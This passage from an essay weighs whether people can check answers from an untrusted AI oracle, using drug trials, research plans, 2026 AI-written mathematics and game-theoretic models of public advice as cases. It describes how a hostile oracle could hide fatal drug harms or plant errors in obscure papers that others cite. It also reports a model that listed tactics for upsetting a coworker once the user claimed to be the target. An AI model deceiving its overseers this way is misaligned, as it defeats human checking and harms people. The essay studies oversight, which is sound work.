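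Formal proofs suit Christiano's claim best, since a short program can check a proof that took a century to find. Drugs are harder to check. People can test a molecule that an oracle proposes without understanding how it works, which supports Christiano. But a trial with 3,000 patients has a 74 per cent chance of missing a fatal reaction that affects one person in 10,000, and that reaction would kill about a hundred of the first million people treated. A three-year trial would also miss any harm that took ten years to appear. An anti-aligned oracle would look for a drug with these hidden harms, which an ordinary drug company has no wish to produce.

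A research plan is harder still to check. Suppose the oracle advises a government to spend ten years on one approach to AI safety and to drop another. Reviewers can verify the budget and the references, but they may need the full ten years to learn whether the approach works. Scientists often judge one another's plans quite well, but those plans mostly come from people who want the work to succeed. We can infer little from that record about how well scientists would judge the plans of an adviser that wanted the work to fail.

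The government could ask for a testable result every few months and stop if no more arrive. This limits how much work a bad plan can waste, but it wouldn't reveal that the abandoned approach was better.

### AI-written mathematics in 2026

Mathematics has since provided a large test of what checkable answers are worth. On 6 October 2026, OpenAI published 722 manuscripts by an unreleased model, after trying the model on about 4,000 problems. Free Press Journal's *OpenAI Publishes 722 AI-Generated Math Manuscripts From An Unreleased Model* reports that the manuscripts are grouped into 372 families. A family can include a main result, its consequences and alternative proofs.

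About 42 per cent of the 372 results (roughly 156) came with a complete proof in Lean. However, *On mass-produced math* (Leech, Fraser and Grietzer, 2026) reports that nobody had confirmed by 10 October that the formal statements matched the original problems.

The danger of a mismatch depends on the statement. One of the most striking results concerns the Riemann zeta function, whose zeros determine how regularly the prime numbers are spaced. The Riemann hypothesis is that all the zeros of interest have real part 1/2, and the new theorem is that none has a real part above 7/8. Its formal statement is nine lines long and uses the standard definition of the function, so Leech and colleagues see little room for rigging. Someone outside OpenAI has also repeated the machine check.

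Readers had to find the errors in the results that had no Lean proofs. Within about a day, OpenAI withdrew three manuscripts because of a sign error. The error invalidated an argument in one paper and a construction that the other two had borrowed, according to Infobae's *Un error obliga a OpenAI a retirar tres estudios matemáticos* (2026). OpenAI also revised fourteen more, some to repair proofs and others to clarify assumptions or correct claims.

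Errors can spread because the papers rely on one another. The proof that no algorithm can decide which polynomial equations have solutions in fractions depends on two other new results from the same release. If each of the three papers had an independent 95 per cent chance of being right, the chance that all three were right would be only 86 per cent. A hostile oracle could hide an error in a dull technical paper and cite that paper in many interesting ones.

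Mathematicians who looked at the manuscripts were cautious. Kevin Buzzard of Imperial College London went through thirty in his area and told New Scientist that seven seemed relevant and only one had a formal proof. Andrew Sutherland of MIT expected most of the results to be correct or repairable but thought some proofs would contain errors, possibly serious ones, as Infobae's *OpenAI publica 700 trabajos matemáticos de IA entre errores y cuestionamientos* (2026) reports. OpenAI had consulted an independent group of mathematicians about how to publish the work, but Exame's *OpenAI divulga 722 manuscritos matemáticos criados por IA ainda não lançada* (2026) notes that this didn't mean the group had approved the proofs.

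Even a machine-checked proof may teach its readers very little. The release includes a proof of the Unique Games Conjecture, which implies that many optimization problems are hard to solve even approximately. Aaronson (2026), in *The Mathocalypse*, was fairly sure of the result because of the Lean proof, although almost no human had understood any of the new proofs yet. His wife, Dana Moshkovitz, had worked on the conjecture for years and found the paper impossible to read without AI help. She asked another OpenAI model, GPT-6 Astra, what a key part of the argument achieved, and it pieced together an answer from all over the text. The Lean check doesn't depend on such an explanation, but a reader who relies on one is trusting a second oracle to explain the first one's answer.

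These results complicate Christiano's claim. Checking the proofs is easier for people than finding them, which they had failed to do for years. But an advisee also has to keep up with the oracle's output. Leech and colleagues estimate very roughly that each result cost \$100 to \$1,000 in computing, while a referee who spent a month on each manuscript would need sixty years to read them all. Where there is no formal proof, the oracle can produce claims much faster than people can check them.

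The best-documented outside checks are of results announced later. On 26 October, OpenAI said that its model had settled the first half of the Yang–Mills problem, which asks whether the equations physicists use for three of the four fundamental forces have a rigorous mathematical basis. Five outside physicists assessed the claim at OpenAI's request and accepted it on 10 November. According to Mint's *AI has proved that a theory underpinning fundamental physics is trustworthy*, they confirmed that the Lean version, about a million lines long, addressed the right problem. They said they "do not claim to fully understand" the 1,147-page written proof. They based their judgment on the Lean version, so a mismatch like the one in OpenAI's Navier–Stokes proof would not affect their conclusion.

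On 20 November, Levent Alpöge of Anthropic announced a proof of the Riemann hypothesis that he had found with Claude, the company's AI model. The proof is about 17 million lines of Lean code, too many for anyone to read. The non-profit that develops Lean ran the proof through its checker and declared "full confidence" in it the next day, as Hindustan Times' *Why mathematicians must rely on machines to check new results* reports.

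Three days later, Anthropic and OpenAI each published a proof of another old conjecture, that computing the permanent of a table of numbers is far harder than computing a similar quantity, the determinant. Anthropic's proof passed three independently written checkers, but Root.cz's *OpenAI a Anthropic předložily důkazy 47 let staré hypotézy VP ≠ VNP* (2026) found no record of a full review by human mathematicians.

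### What the theorems are good for

Alice gave the Riemann hypothesis as an example of a question for the provability oracle, but knowing the answer wouldn't obviously make AI safer. Several other results are correct theorems that are also far from any practical benefit. One of the October papers speeds up the Fourier transform, a calculation used throughout signal processing, from about $n \log n$ steps to about $n (\log n)^{0.9999999999999}$. For a billion numbers, ignoring constant factors, that saves about a hundredth of one step. Another proves that certain quantum operations become efficient given a suitable black box, but gives no efficient way to build the box.

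A more useful answer came in November, when OpenAI published a method for the Fourier transform that takes about $n\sqrt{\log n}$ steps. For a billion numbers, that would be five to six times fewer than the usual $n\log n$. According to Root.cz, the practical gain will depend on how well programs for the method run on real hardware.

The release also bears on Bob's point about choosing the theorems. Some of the questions were so specialized, or so contrary to what experts believed, that several mathematicians doubted whether anyone at OpenAI had thought of them. They suggested that the model might have posed the questions itself, and OpenAI didn't respond when Scientific American asked. If they are right, AI can already do some of what Bob considered the hard part. But letting an untrusted oracle choose its own theorems would give it the freedom that Bob wanted to deny it.

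*Claude and Levent Alpöge Prove the Riemann Hypothesis*, by thezvi, quotes Yudkowsky's alarmed reaction to the proof. He expects the same methods to "make AI very good at anything you can definitely test", including building better AI. This somewhat weakens the claim that checkable answers can't change much, because they may change a great deal by making AI more capable, without helping anyone make it safe.

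### When a correct answer helps an attacker

Some correct answers are dangerous because other people can use them to do harm. An oracle that finds a flaw in a widely used program can prove its claim by demonstrating a break-in. The program's owner can then repair the flaw, but a criminal who learns of it first can exploit it.

Mattsson and colleagues study this problem with an AI that advises a defender and an attacker in a game played once, where whatever one gains the other loses. Suppose the defender can guard either a vault or an office, and the attacker can attack either. The defender loses 3 if the attacker chooses the unguarded vault, 1 if he chooses the unguarded office, and nothing if he chooses the guarded place. She does best by guarding the vault with probability 3/4 and the office otherwise, which makes her expected loss 0.75 wherever he attacks.

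Now suppose the AI publishes this advice. The thief can see that she will use both options, so he looks for the mix of attacks that makes her expected loss the same whichever place she guards. If he attacks the vault with probability $q$, her expected loss is $3q$ if she guards the office and $1-q$ if she guards the vault. These are equal at $q = 1/4$, which is his best strategy. In a game with thousands of options, finding out which ones matter may be too hard for either player alone, but once the AI has published its advice to her, he only has to solve a set of linear equations.

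The theorem says that three things can't all be true:

- In every game of this kind, the advice lets the defender work out her best strategy.
- In at least one such game, the attacker still lacks the information to work out his.
- The attacker can see the same advice as the defender, together with everything needed to interpret it.

The proof assumes that the attacker can solve systems of linear equations and any problem the defender can solve. It also assumes that both players know the payoffs and that the games are free of certain exact ties, as almost all games are. The theorem is interesting only if the attacker couldn't solve every such game without help, which computer scientists believe but have not proved. Any two of the conditions are then compatible. The AI can advise the defender privately, advise everyone, or say nothing.

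Public advice can still help the defender without contradicting the theorem. In the vault game, she can hold her expected loss to 0.75 even if the thief reads everything. Without advice, she might guard the office too often and lose more.

In a second model, about missing information, public advice can be worthless to her. A treasure lies in one of two places with equal probability, and each player searches one. A player who finds it alone gets 1 and the other gets 0. If both choose the same place, each gets 1/2 on average.

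| Who knows where the treasure is | Defender's average payoff |
|---|---|
| Nobody | 1/2 |
| Only the defender | 3/4 |
| Both players | 1/2 |

With private advice, the defender always goes to the right place. Half the time the attacker is elsewhere and she gets 1, and half the time he is there too and she gets 1/2. With public advice, both always go to the right place, so she always gets 1/2. She gains nothing from public advice, even though it is true and she can confirm it by digging.

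Telling both players only part of the truth sometimes works better than telling them all of it. Mattsson and colleagues describe a game with four equally likely situations. In two, only the defender's choice affects the result, and in the other two, only the attacker's does. If the AI announces the situation every time, each player wins half the games. If it announces the situation only when the defender's choice matters, she wins all of those games and half of the rest, or 3/4 in total, even though the attacker hears everything the AI says. Finding the best policy for what to reveal can be computationally very hard.

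An honest adviser can even leave the defender worse off than no adviser. Suppose a company's security is equally likely to be strong or weak, and an attacker who doesn't know which makes a minor attack, leaving the company with a payoff of 2. Now add an AI that can publicly prove that the security is strong. Whenever the security is strong, the AI will prove it, because the attacker then stays away and the company gets 3. When the AI is silent, the attacker concludes that the security is weak and launches a major attack, leaving the company with −10. The company's average payoff falls from 2 to −3.5. The company could avoid this if the AI could commit in advance to staying silent.

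The other solution is to advise only defenders. AI companies already do some of this by giving selected organizations early access to their strongest models. An AI could also ask questions that a real defender would find easier to answer than an attacker would, or encrypt its advice so that only the defender can read it. Defenders and attackers are difficult to tell apart by their requests alone. Claude Opus 5.5 refused to help a user plan how to make a coworker unhappy, but it listed suitable tactics when the user claimed to be the target. An attacker might also behave like a defender through several conversations if the advice he hoped to get later was worth the trouble.
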